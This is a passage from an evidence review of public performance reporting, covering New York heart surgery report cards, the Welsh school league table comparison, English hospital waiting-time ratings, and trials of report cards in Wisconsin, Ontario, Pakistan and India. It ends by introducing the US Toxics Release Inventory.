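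Some New York patients went to Ohio for bypass surgery. *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes* (Omoigui, Miller and colleagues, 1996) covers 9,442 bypass operations at the Cleveland Clinic from 1989 to 1993. Of the 482 patients from New York, 44 per cent had already had open heart surgery, compared with 21.5 per cent of those from Ohio and 37 per cent of those from other states. The death rate was 5.2 per cent for the New York patients and about 3 per cent for the other American patients. There was no such gap between 1980 and 1988.

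This pattern suggests that some surgeons in New York were sending difficult cases away, but too few patients were involved to explain the statewide fall in deaths. The Cleveland Clinic operated on fewer than 100 New Yorkers a year, while hospitals in New York performed more than 14,000 bypass operations a year. Peterson and colleagues found that, among all older New Yorkers who had bypass surgery, the share going out of state fell from 12.5 per cent in 1987 to 11.3 per cent in 1992. They also found that older heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. Surgeons may still have avoided the very sickest patients, because access can improve on average while a small group loses it.

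McLean's *The Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* found that states with report cards had 114 Medicare bypass operations per million residents in 2008, compared with 152 in other states. McLean attributed the gap to cautious surgeons, but he had only one year of data and could not tell whether the gap existed before the report cards.

Zhang tested whether hospitals gave their riskiest patients to their best surgeons. She followed heart attack patients who arrived through New York's emergency departments between 1986 and 1993. Across the state, the reports made no difference to which surgeons treated the riskiest patients. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals competed hardest, good surgeons took on more of the risky cases after the hospital reports came out. That effect weakened once surgeons' own results were public. This supports the theoretical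 argument for publishing results by hospital, but only in one part of the state.

Angioplasty reports created a similar problem for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood to keep their organs working. Many of these patients die even with good treatment, so a doctor who accepts them risks a bad score. *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, from HealthDay, describes a survey of New York's angioplasty doctors. In it, 79 per cent agreed that publication had influenced whether they treated certain patients, and 83 per cent agreed that patients who might benefit from angioplasty may not receive it because of the reports.

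New York later left some patients in shock out of its angioplasty reports. This removes a reason to refuse them, but readers can no longer see how well hospitals treat them. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* (2019) found that, in states that published results, such patients were less likely to receive a mechanical device to support the heart and more likely to die. Among those whose shock came with a heart attack, however, the difference in deaths was not significant.

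### What followed a bad rating

Cutler and colleagues followed individual hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999 rather than comparing states. In the year after the state first listed a hospital as having significantly more deaths than expected, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10 per cent of an average hospital's volume. Nearly all of them were lower-risk patients. Hospitals that the state listed as significantly better than average had no clear increase in patients.

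The risk-adjusted death rate at the badly rated hospitals also fell. It had averaged 3.8 per cent before the listing, and was 1.2 percentage points lower in the first year afterwards and 1.3 points lower in the third. Refusing sick patients is unlikely to explain the fall, since these hospitals kept their high-risk patients and lost healthier ones.

Part of the drop could be death rates returning to normal after an unlucky year. The ratings used operations from two or three years earlier, so much of any such return should have happened before they were published. However, the unlucky year would still raise the average before the rating and exaggerate the fall. Hospitals with good ratings provide a rough check. If luck explained the whole drop, their death rates should have risen noticeably afterwards, but they rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The check is imperfect because good luck has less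 room to lower a rate that is already low.

Cutler and colleagues couldn't tell whether hospitals improved to win back patients or to protect their reputations. They also couldn't tell whether the patients who left had surgery elsewhere or not at all. Zhang describes how one hospital responded. An internal review found that its best surgeon was so busy with planned operations that two surgeons without good training in adult heart surgery were handling most of the urgent cases. The hospital hired another surgeon to take over some of the planned work, gave the difficult cases to its best surgeon and asked the two without good training to stop doing bypasses.

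Some patients, or the doctors who referred them, did respond to the surgeons' results. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities*, compared the choices of 13,078 Medicare patients in 1991 and 1992. They split each surgeon's adjusted death rate into a part that people could have guessed from facts such as the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and a part that only the report revealed. Before publication, the second part had no significant effect on patients' choices. Afterwards, each additional percentage point in that part reduced the odds of choosing the surgeon by 6 per cent. The effect was almost the same for black and white patients, but there was none for patients from areas where few people had finished high school.

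After publication, patients from these less educated areas became more likely to have surgeons whose death rates looked high even without the report. Mukamel and colleagues suspected that better surgeons' lists had filled up with patients who used the information. If so, publication moved some patients to safer surgeons by displacing others. The total number of deaths could then stay the same, at least until better surgeons took on more patients or weaker ones improved.

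The effect on choice may also have faded. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) examined New York's reports from 1989 to 2002. Patients who chose a top-quarter hospital or surgeon from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Yet market share did not shift from poor performers to good ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cutler and colleagues, who found losses only at hospitals officially rated as bad, and significant losses only in the first year.

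Surgeons reacted more strongly. Jha and Epstein found that those with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. These departures could improve care even if no patients read the figures, but they could also include competent surgeons who had been unlucky.

More recent evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that the reports still have little influence on the choice of surgeon. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2021) examined bypass operations there from 2008 to 2017. A better-than-expected death rate on the state's report card did not significantly affect whether patients chose a surgeon, but a rating of at least four stars on a website where patients review doctors did. Patients also tended to avoid surgeons who had done too few operations to receive a report card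 score, so they or their doctors may have considered experience.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of heart and chest surgery published up to January 2026. It found signs of modest improvement in some outcomes and continuing concern that surgeons avoid high-risk cases. It did not pool results or formally grade the quality of the studies, so it does not settle the earlier disputes.

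New York's death rate fell by more than transfers to other states can explain. But the rate in Massachusetts fell by a similar amount, so the fall can't be credited mainly to publication. The better evidence that publication mattered comes from badly rated hospitals and surgeons, where the response followed the rating. Most of that response seems to have come from inside the profession, through the change pathway, with patients playing a small part. Some surgeons almost certainly avoided risky patients in the early years. It remains uncertain whether this caused more deaths than better surgery prevented, because the study that best addresses the question ends in 1994 and uses patients' past hospital bills to measure their health.

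## School and hospital league tables in England and Wales

New York began publishing its heart surgeons' results within about two years of starting to measure them, so the effects of measuring and publishing are hard to separate. In 2001 the Welsh government stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools but continued to collect exam results, while England kept its tables. That year England also began publishing star ratings for its hospitals, and Wales and Scotland did not. Researchers could therefore compare neighbouring countries with similar public services, one of which publicly ranked its schools and hospitals.

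### Wales drops its school tables

From 1992 England and Wales published tables each November of every secondary school's results in GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grade C or above. After devolution gave Wales control of its own schools, its ministers wanted an alternative to what they saw as England's consumerist approach to public services. In July 2001 they announced that Wales would stop publishing the tables. The national curriculum, school inspections and parents' right to state a preference between schools stayed much the same in both countries.

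Wales gave up the annual newspaper comparison of every school, but schools could still publish their own results, and local authorities still used the figures to challenge them. In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) looked at 17 schools in Cardiff and found that 12 had recent results on their website or in their annual report. The other five had significantly worse results than the local average, as the theory of unravelling predicts.

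Burgess and colleagues compared pupils who took their GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. The 2001 pupils belong in the "before" group because they sat their exams before ministers announced that Wales would stop publishing the tables. The researchers left out the 2002 and 2003 pupils, who had chosen their courses while the tables still existed. They paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 English ones that had similar exam results, poverty, funding and local competition before the change. Moving up one grade in one GCSE, such as from a C to a B, adds one point to a pupil's score.

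| Matched schools | Average GCSE points per pupil, 2000–01 | The same, 2004–08 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Wales | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |

Results improved in both countries, but by 2.2 points less in Wales. Burgess and colleagues put the loss at 1.92 points per pupil after allowing for pupils' test scores at 14, school spending and other changes at each school. This is about the same as every pupil getting a D instead of a B in one subject. The share of pupils with five good passes was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers compared the loss to the effect of raising class sizes from 30 to 38, although the loss is less than a tenth of a standard deviation in pupils' scores. The journal version, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), reached the same main conclusions.

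In the quarter of schools whose pupils had done worst at 14, the loss was 3.2 points, and the share of pupils with five good passes fell 7.3 percentage points behind. In the top quarter, the estimated loss was 0.7 points, which could be chance. Schools with the most poor pupils also lost much more than those with the fewest. Burgess and colleagues suggested that the best schools were less affected because people already knew which local schools were best, and those schools were usually full with or without a table.

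Many critics of league tables expect them to increase segregation, because better-off parents can use them to find the schools with the most advantaged pupils. Burgess and colleagues measured how unevenly poor pupils, and pupils with high and low test scores at age 11, were spread across schools. They found no clear change after Wales dropped its tables. One test gave weak evidence that Welsh schools had become slightly more segregated by poverty, the opposite of what the critics would expect. But the researchers could follow intakes for only a few years, and a school's intake changes slowly.

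The loss in exam points was about as large in areas with few competing schools as in areas with many. If parents' choices had been driving improvement, the loss should have been larger where they had more schools to choose from. Burgess and colleagues concluded that parents' choices were probably not the main pathway, and that low-scoring Welsh schools had instead escaped the pressure of public embarrassment. They inferred this from administrative records by ruling out other explanations, so it is less secure than the finding that Welsh results fell behind.

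### The critics' case

In *Do league tables really improve test scores?* (2014), the statistician Harvey Goldstein rejected the study's conclusion that league tables raise results. He had long argued that most schools' scores are too uncertain to rank, and he doubted that publishing them could raise standards. He accepted that Welsh results had fallen behind England's but thought there were other plausible reasons.

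One possible explanation for Welsh grades falling behind was that exam standards had drifted apart. Most Welsh pupils took exams set by the Welsh board, WJEC, while few English pupils did. If WJEC had become stricter than the English boards, Welsh grades would have fallen behind even if Welsh pupils knew just as much. Burgess and colleagues had written in 2010 that a national framework ensured that qualifications were comparable, but that is an assumption about how the boards behaved, not a test of it. The best Welsh schools did not noticeably fall behind, which is some evidence against a general tightening of grades, since that should have hurt them too. But the boards could still have drifted apart at the lower grades, which matter most in weaker schools.

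Goldstein also argued that Wales had abolished national tests for younger pupils along with the tables, so Welsh teenagers might have done worse in their GCSEs because they had less practice at sitting exams. He admitted that this was somewhat speculative, and the dates count against it. Burgess and colleagues record that Wales ended external tests at 11 in 2005 and at 14 in 2006, and they used Welsh pupils' scores from the earlier tests in their analysis. The gap in GCSE results opened in 2005 and was widest in 2006, among pupils who had taken both sets of tests. Only the 2008 pupils had missed the tests at 14, and by then the gap had narrowed.

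The objection that many other things were changing in Wales is harder to answer. Burgess and colleagues had data on hundreds of schools, but only one country that abolished its tables. Their calculations allow for schools in the same local authority having something in common, but not for an unrelated change that affected the whole of Wales. Goldstein suggested dividing England into regions and comparing their trends, which the study did not do. If some English regions had fallen behind the others by as much as Wales did, without losing their tables, the Welsh result would look much less remarkable.

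The study included several other checks. Few pupils moved to private schools or across the border, so changes in who attended Welsh schools can't explain the gap. When the analysis used only one "before" and one "after" figure for each school, to avoid overstating certainty, the loss fell to 1.2 points but stayed statistically significant. The study also compared primary schools, where neither country changed its policy on league tables. Welsh primary schools did not fall behind English ones, so a general decline in Welsh education after devolution is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is less reliable in the later years, when it uses teachers' assessments of their own pupils, which the two countries may not have made in the same way.

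The timing of the loss also fits the researchers' explanation poorly. The matched schools showed no loss in 2004, three years after the tables ended. The loss was 2.1 points in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008. A delay before schools relaxed could explain the late start, but not why the loss roughly halved between 2006 and 2008.

A change in vocational qualifications fits these dates better. Some pupils took vocational courses that counted towards their GCSE points, and new versions of these courses arrived in England in 2005 and in Wales in 2007. Burgess and colleagues thought the effect was negligible because the new courses replaced old ones and supplied only 4.3 per cent of an average English pupil's points in 2006. But 4.3 per cent of about 44 points is 1.9 points, as much as the whole estimated loss. The effect is therefore negligible only if Welsh pupils were earning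 a similar number of points from the older courses, and the researchers had no Welsh figures to check this. However, the gap changed in much the same way over time in schools with strong and weak pupils, which supports their view because weak pupils relied more on vocational courses.

### Which results should count

Goldstein pointed out that schools do much more than produce exam scores. Burgess and colleagues agreed that they had no data on broader aims or on teachers' morale, so Welsh schools could have taught less to the exam and educated their pupils better. The average points score, which newspapers did not use for ranking, fell behind in Wales by about as much as the share of pupils with five good passes, which was the ranked figure. This is some evidence that English schools were not merely working on the ranked figure. Both measures count the same exams, however, so comparing them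 reveals little about anything else that schools teach.

In *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* (Burgess, 2011), one of the researchers looked at PISA, the OECD's international tests for 15-year-olds. Between 2006 and 2009 Welsh scores fell in reading, maths and science, and the gap with England widened. Pupils in all countries sit the same tests, so differences between exam boards can't explain the decline. Burgess also argued that schools can't prepare pupils for PISA, and that it should reward the broader education that Welsh schools were supposedly free to give.

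But both PISA rounds took place well after 2001, so they can't show whether the decline began when the tables ended. The GCSE gap was also narrowing in 2007 and 2008, while the PISA gap grew. And the Welsh pupils who took PISA in 2009 had not taken the national tests at 14, so Goldstein's point about practice applies more strongly to the PISA results than to the GCSE results.

The Welsh study remains good evidence that publishing results can matter even when officials already have them. Neither a lack of test practice nor pupils changing schools explains the GCSE gap. A drift in exam standards, the vocational courses or some other change in Wales could explain part of it, but these data don't show how much.

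### Hospital waiting times

In the late 1990s patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) could wait 18 months or more for a planned operation. In 2000 the English government promised to cut the maximum wait in stages from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It enforced the promise through the star ratings it published from 2001 to 2005. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that six of the nine key targets for hospitals concerned waiting. Twelve hospital trusts got no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

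Wales increased its health spending at a similar rate to England but treated its targets more as hopes than as requirements. It gave hospitals 104 targets in 2003–04 and let some miss their waiting targets without telling the public. Managers believed that failure would bring them extra money. Patients could look up likely waits by hospital and specialist on a website, but nobody ranked the hospitals.

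Besley and colleagues compared waiting lists in England and Wales every three months from 1999 to 2006. At a typical English hospital, the limits of 18, 15 and 12 months were each enough to eliminate longer waits. The nine-month limit cut the number of patients waiting between nine and 12 months by 67 per cent. Some hospitals achieved this partly by leaving other patients to wait longer. Besley and colleagues found little sign that the quality of care had suffered, although they had few measures of it.

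Scotland provides another comparison, because it neither ranked its hospitals nor punished their managers for long waits. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) estimated that the English policy cut the proportion of patients waiting over six months by about 20 per cent, and over a year by about 60 per cent. Allowing for changes in staffing reduced the estimated fall in six-month waits from 6.1 to 3.7 percentage points, so extra staff probably explain some of the improvement. A later paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the average wait had fallen by 13 days, with no apparent cut in emergency care.

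Scotland's published figures would have given a misleading comparison with England. They left out some patients, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose cases the health service considered a low priority. The excluded patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting in December 2002. The published lists showed almost nobody waiting over a year between 1997 and 2004, but the average share was about 12 per cent when these patients were included. Propper and colleagues obtained the unpublished figures and found that the English policy had reduced long waits with either set.

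### Publicity, targets and the fear of dismissal

*The success of 'naming and shaming'*, a 2013 article by Bevan and Wilson, covers both the school and hospital comparisons with Wales. According to the University of Bristol's summary, Bevan and Wilson concluded that damage to reputations was the main reason England did better. The school study gives this view some support, because the main thing Wales removed was the public comparison. The hospital studies can't confirm it, because England introduced tougher targets, public ratings and the threat of dismissal together. A chief executive who feared headlines about a hospital with no stars would also have feared losing the job. Propper and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions.

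Targets alone probably did little. England had officially limited waits to 18 months since 1995, but hospitals cleared their longest waits only when failure began to have consequences. Wales also had targets from 2001, with much less effect. It is harder to say whether publicity would have worked without the threat of dismissal, or the threat without publicity, because none of the three countries tried either. A government could have tested how much publicity added by sending hospitals their star ratings in confidence and still dismissing the managers of the worst ones.

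The improvement in English waiting times did not last. The Nuffield Trust's *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients' rights to timely care* reports that the NHS last met a majority of its waiting targets in 2015. It attributes the failure to targets that the NHS could not meet with the money and capacity it had. Hospitals had met the earlier targets while their budgets were growing quickly.

### Ratings since 2010

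Bevan and Wilson warned that rankings can be hard for governments to sustain because they are unpopular with the organisations they shame. Policy in both countries has since changed several times. In February 2011 the Welsh education minister announced that Wales would grade its schools, and performance bands began that December. *Raising attainment in schools*, the University of Bristol's account of its own research's influence, quotes a Welsh government adviser who called the study of league tables "quite seminal". Wales introduced national reading and numeracy tests in 2013, according to Tes, a magazine for teachers.

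Wales later replaced the bands with colour-coded categories, then abolished those too in 2022. Estyn, the Welsh schools inspectorate, stopped giving schools summary grades the same year. After Welsh scores fell sharply in the PISA results of December 2023, the Institute for Fiscal Studies argued that Wales should make more use of data on its schools, and that it could do so without bringing back league tables.

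England still publishes school exam results, but its inspectorate, Ofsted, no longer gives state schools an overall grade such as "good" or "inadequate". In December 2023 a coroner ruled that an Ofsted inspection had contributed to a head teacher's suicide, and the government dropped the overall grade in September 2024. Since November 2025 Ofsted has issued report cards that grade several aspects of a school separately on a five-point scale. Parents can now see where a school is weak, but they can't rank schools as easily. Hibbard and her colleagues thought a report had to make ranking easy, among other things, to threaten an organisation's reputation.

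English hospitals have moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service, began ranking trusts in quarterly league tables. It promised the best performers more freedom and the worst closer supervision, much as under the star ratings. *Snakes and ladders* (2026), by the Health Foundation, a health charity, identifies five problems with the new tables and recommends making them simpler and more consistent. In December 2026 Bennett's *NHS Corridor Care League Tables* (2026) reported plans to publish tables on how often hospitals treat patients in corridors. NHS England's *Statistical publications consultation* (2026) repeats a promise to make the NHS the most transparent health system in the world, but proposes to publish less of other kinds of data by reducing the more than 200 sets of reports it now publishes.

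## Trials and surveys of who responds to published results

England's hospital ratings were combined with targets and dismissals, but other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of publicity. Some asked patients whether they had used a report. Others ran trials in which some organisations got a public report and the rest got a private one, a later one or none.

### Whether patients use the ratings

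Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, telephoned 474 people who had had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania during the previous year. The state's guide to surgeons' and hospitals' death rates was about four years old at the time of the survey, in 1996. Ninety-three of the patients had heard of it, but only 56 of them before their operation. Eleven said the ratings had a moderate or major effect on their choice. Only four of those eleven, fewer than 1 per cent of everyone surveyed, could correctly state the rating of their surgeon or hospital.

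After interviewers described the guide to the other patients, 56 per cent were interested in seeing a copy, and 58 per cent said they would probably or definitely change surgeons if theirs had a higher death rate than expected. But these answers were hypothetical. Before their actual operations, patients had little time to decide and knew of few other hospitals within reach.

Patients may not need to read surgeons' ratings if their doctors do, but doctors don't seem to use them much either. According to Relias Media's *How many patients really use quality report cards?*, Schneider and Epstein suggested that patients rely on the referring doctor to judge a surgeon. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral* reports that almost all the New York cardiologists surveyed in 2011 knew about the state's report cards, which were by then 20 years old, but they made little use of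 them and rarely discussed them with patients.

Prang and colleagues list several later experiments that gave people ratings directly, with mixed results. Gourevitch and colleagues (2019) tested whether ratings affected where American women gave birth. Of the women who received the information, 6.8 per cent chose a hospital with a low rate of caesareans, compared with 7.0 per cent of the others. In Michigan, Martino and colleagues (2012) encouraged people to use a report on family doctors, and those people chose doctors with more satisfied patients but not with clearly better clinical scores. Dutch family doctors who received hospital report cards sent slightly more breast cancer patients to the better hospitals, but did not clearly change their referrals for cataract, hip or knee operations.

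Familiarity may matter more to patients than ratings. In a 2008 Kaiser Family Foundation survey, cited by MDedge, 41 per cent of Americans believed their local hospitals differed greatly in quality, but 59 per cent said they would choose a familiar one. People may also feel they have no choice. Participants in *Citizen perspectives on the use of publicly reported primary care performance information*, a study in three Canadian provinces, saw the shortage of family doctors as a major barrier to using ratings and worried that "doctor shopping" would make access less equal.

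Insurers in New York seem to have taken more notice of surgeons' death rates than patients did. Mukamel and colleagues report that these rates influenced which surgeons were given contracts by managed care organisations, a type of American health insurer.

### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin study tested whether hospitals would respond to publicity even if patients did not switch hospitals. *QualityCounts*, the employers' report on 24 hospitals around Madison, came out in autumn 2001. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. Most hospitals did well on surgery, but eight had poor scores for maternity care and three for heart care. Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. They surveyed the hospitals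 after nine months and checked their results after two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of maternity improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of heart care improvement activities, out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
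| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 12 |

All three groups put most of their general effort into the same things, such as pain control and preventing falls, but they differed in the areas the report covered. Among hospitals with poor maternity scores, those in the private group knew as much about their results as those in the public group but were far less likely to act on them. Hospitals often improve after an unusually bad result, but that should have helped all three groups equally.

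A second analysis weakens the case for publicity. When Hibbard and colleagues gave more weight to larger hospitals and more reliable scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount. The result changed mainly because of one large regional hospital in the public group, which had got worse. Without it, the public group again improved more than the private group, but the researchers had no reason to exclude it apart from its effect on the result. The public group improved more than the group with no report in both analyses, and the private group also did so in the second.

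The hospitals in the public group were also not chosen at random. They were included because they served the area where the employers operated, and earlier dealings with those employers may have made them more responsive. They also had more room to improve, since only 5 per cent started with better than expected maternity scores, compared with 21 per cent of the private group and 26 per cent of the group with no report. That difference could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in record-keeping rather than better care. When Hibbard and colleagues asked hospitals in the public report how their scores would rise, 15 per cent said only through changes in how they coded their records.

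Hibbard and colleagues compared 2,234 hospital stays by the employers' staff and their families in the year before and the year after the report, and found no shift towards better hospitals or away from worse ones. With so few stays spread over 24 hospitals, the study could have missed a small shift. Staff at poorly rated hospitals didn't expect the report to reduce their market share either, though they thought it would harm their public image.

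The hospitals were right to expect some damage to their image. Before the report, 40 per cent of the people surveyed could name a poorly rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63 per cent of those who had seen or heard about the report could, though this fell to 46 per cent after two years. Only 10 per cent of those who knew about the report had used it within two years to choose or recommend a hospital, but almost half had discussed it with others. This pattern fits reputational pressure better than competition for patients, though it may be specific to places like Madison, where changing hospital usually meant changing doctor.

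### Early and delayed publication in Ontario

*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) describes EFFECT, a trial in Ontario in which researchers randomly assigned 44 hospital organisations to have their results published in January 2004 and 42 in September 2005. The report card showed how often each hospital gave patients recommended care, using 12 measures for heart attacks, such as whether patients received aspirin within six hours, and six for heart failure. The researchers' own nurses took the figures from medical records, so hospitals could not inflate them.

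The first release led to more than 100 television, radio and newspaper stories. Tu and colleagues then examined the care that both groups gave between April 2004 and March 2005, before the second group received its results.

| | Early group, before | Early group, after | Delayed group, before | Delayed group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart attack care given | 57.4% | 65.6% | 56.5% | 63.6% |
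| Recommended heart failure care given | 54.8% | 54.6% | 51.8% | 53.6% |
| Heart attack patients who died within 30 days | 11.7% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Heart failure patients who died within a year | 32.6% | 30.3% | 33.2% | 32.9% |

The first two rows show the main outcomes the researchers had chosen to test whether publication worked. After adjustment for the hospitals' starting points, the early group did better by 1.5 percentage points on heart attack care and 0.6 points on heart failure care. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The trial makes an average gain much larger than five points unlikely, but it can't exclude a smaller one. Two of the 18 individual measures improved significantly more in the early group, but chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result.

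The results for deaths are harder to interpret. After adjustment, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, or about a fifth fewer deaths. The plausible range was 0.1 to 4.9 points, so the result only just reached statistical significance. It was one of ten comparisons of death rates. All ten favoured the early group, four of them significantly, but some cover the same patients. The report card didn't include death rates, so the hospitals had no published death rate to protect, and the two groups' patients were equally ill.

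Tu and colleagues suggested that many small local changes had added up to fewer deaths, even though measured care was no better. For example, ten hospitals in the early group said they had begun to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist. But in the trial, the rate at which emergency doctors made this decision rose almost as much in the delayed group (from 69 to 86 per cent) as in the early group (from 64 to 84 per cent). The fall in deaths may be real, but it needs confirming in another trial.

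The publicity also affected the delayed hospitals. Nearly half of them reported starting work on heart attack care in response to the first report card, compared with 73 per cent of the early group. This would have made the groups more alike and any effect harder to detect. The early group reported more activity, but measured care differed little between the groups, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on what hospitals in Wisconsin said they were doing.

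The two studies may disagree partly because they looked at different hospitals. In Wisconsin the clearest gains were among poor performers, while the Ontario results are averages over good and bad hospitals. The Ontario figures were also published in January 2004 but covered patients treated between April 1999 and March 2001, so a manager could reasonably dismiss them as out of date. Even a poor rating doesn't reliably lead to improvement. A study of Cleveland by Baker and colleagues (2003), which Campanella and colleagues include in their review, found no significant link between being labelled an outlier and later changes in a hospital's death rates.

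### School report cards in Pakistani villages

Schools in rural Pakistan responded more strongly than Ontario's hospitals did. In *Report Cards*, Andrabi, Das and Khwaja (2017) tested about 12,000 primary school pupils in 112 villages in Punjab. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, they gave parents and schools a two-page report card. One page showed the child's scores in English, maths and Urdu, and the other showed the average scores of every school in the village. Parents and schools also learned that the researchers would repeat the exercise a year later.

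A year later, average test scores were 0.11 standard deviations higher in the villages with report cards, where pupils had gained 42 per cent more during the year than pupils elsewhere. Private school fees were 17 per cent lower, and the share of primary-age children in school was about three percentage points higher. The programme cost about $1 per child, roughly equal to the average saving in fees across all pupils.

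It may seem odd that schools charged less while teaching better. Andrabi and colleagues explain it with a model in which parents can't be sure how good a school is. Suppose that good teaching costs a school $10 a year per child and poor teaching costs $6. A school could charge the fee of a good school, teach badly and hope that parents didn't notice. If a share D of parents would notice and leave, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

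(fee − 10) × D ≥ (10 − 6) × (1 − D)

The left side is the profit lost on children who leave, and the right side is the money saved on those who stay. If half of parents would notice, the fee must be at least $14 to keep the school honest. If a report card raises that share to 80 per cent, $11 is enough. Better information therefore reduces the extra profit good schools can earn.

The results fit this model. The private schools with the highest scores cut their fees most, by about a quarter, and their scores stayed about the same. At private schools with low scores, pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations. These schools also cut their break times by about 12 minutes a day, although this could be due to chance. Government schools improved by 0.09 standard deviations, a borderline result. They charge no fees and rarely close, so competition is unlikely to explain their gain. Parents in villages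 with report cards were more likely to have met their child's teacher or to know the teacher's name, so Andrabi and colleagues suspect that parents put pressure on teachers.

Few pupils changed schools, and those who stayed gained as much as everyone else, so most of the improvement came through the change pathway. Fear of losing pupils may still have motivated the schools, since the figures on switching don't capture a school that improved in time to keep its pupils. Low-scoring private schools were 12.5 percentage points more likely to close in villages with report cards, or about six extra closures.

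Several features of these villages made a strong response more likely. Children rarely attended school outside their village, so the report card covered nearly all the schools that parents could choose from. Villages had seven schools on average, many of them close together. Private schools set their own fees and depended on them for income. A Wisconsin hospital whose patients were tied to its doctors had much less to lose from a poor report. Private schools with low scores gained 0.40 standard deviations in the villages with the most competition and 0.15 in the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

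The Pakistani trial gave information to parents and schools together, so it can't show which of them needed it. *Improving learning outcomes through information provision* (Afridi, Barooah and Somanathan, 2017) reports an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that varied who received a comparison of local schools, and tested pupils at 159 schools in 72 villages. Scores did not improve where schools received the comparison but parents received only their own child's results and the class average. When parents received the comparison too, scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations among private school pupils but did not change among government school pupils.

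This is unusually direct evidence that telling an organisation how it compares may do little until its users know too. Unlike in Pakistan, however, the gain seems to have come from pupils moving to better schools (the selection pathway). The experiment was also small. It assigned whole village councils, each covering three or four villages, to five groups, so each group probably contained only a handful of councils.

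Information had less effect elsewhere when it didn't let parents compare schools. Afridi and colleagues cite an experiment in the Indian district of Jaunpur, where Banerjee and colleagues (2010) told villagers the average scores of local children and found no improvement. Andrabi and colleagues point out that the villagers were not told each school's scores.

### Reviews of the health care evidence

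*Can the public release of performance data in health care* is a 2018 review by Metcalfe and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. The review applied strict inclusion rules and admitted 12 studies, four of them trials that randomly assigned groups. It found low-certainty evidence that publication makes little or no difference to patients' long-term choices, health care providers' decisions, or providers' overall performance, though the last conclusion rests on one study. It also found low-certainty evidence from five studies that publication slightly improves some outcomes for patients, and from one study that disadvantaged people may respond differently.

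Low certainty means the true effect could be quite different from the estimate. The review found no evidence on purchasers' decisions or on harm. Publication may still cause harm, since studies of heart surgery outside the review found signs that surgeons avoided risky patients. Metcalfe and colleagues concluded that the evidence was inadequate to guide policy directly.

Prang and colleagues, who searched for studies up to April 2020, were more positive. They reviewed 45 studies and found "moderate" evidence that publication encourages efforts to improve, informs patients' choices and improves clinical outcomes. But unlike Cochrane, they called evidence moderate if more than half of the studies found a significant benefit, however small. They also counted Besley and colleagues' study of English waiting times as a positive result for public reporting, although hospital chief executives in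 England could also lose their jobs over the published ratings.

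## Pollution and workplace violations made public

Patients who read a bad report on a hospital can sometimes choose another, but people who live beside a chemical plant are rarely its customers, so the plant loses few sales when they learn what it emits. The selection pathway therefore matters little for pollution and safety records. If publicity improves these records, it must work through investors, neighbours, workers, regulators or managers who dislike bad press.

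### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The next summer, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Americans began asking what nearby factories stored and released. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), according to *TRI Laws and Regulatory Activities* by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator.

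A site in a covered industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, that means making or processing more than 25,000 pounds a year, or using more than 10,000 pounds in some other way, such as for cleaning. The site reports how many pounds of each chemical it released to air, water and land. A 1990 law also requires it to report how it manages its waste and what it does to produce less of it. EPA publishes the figures for each site by name, and more than 21,000 sites reported for 2024, according to EPA (2025).

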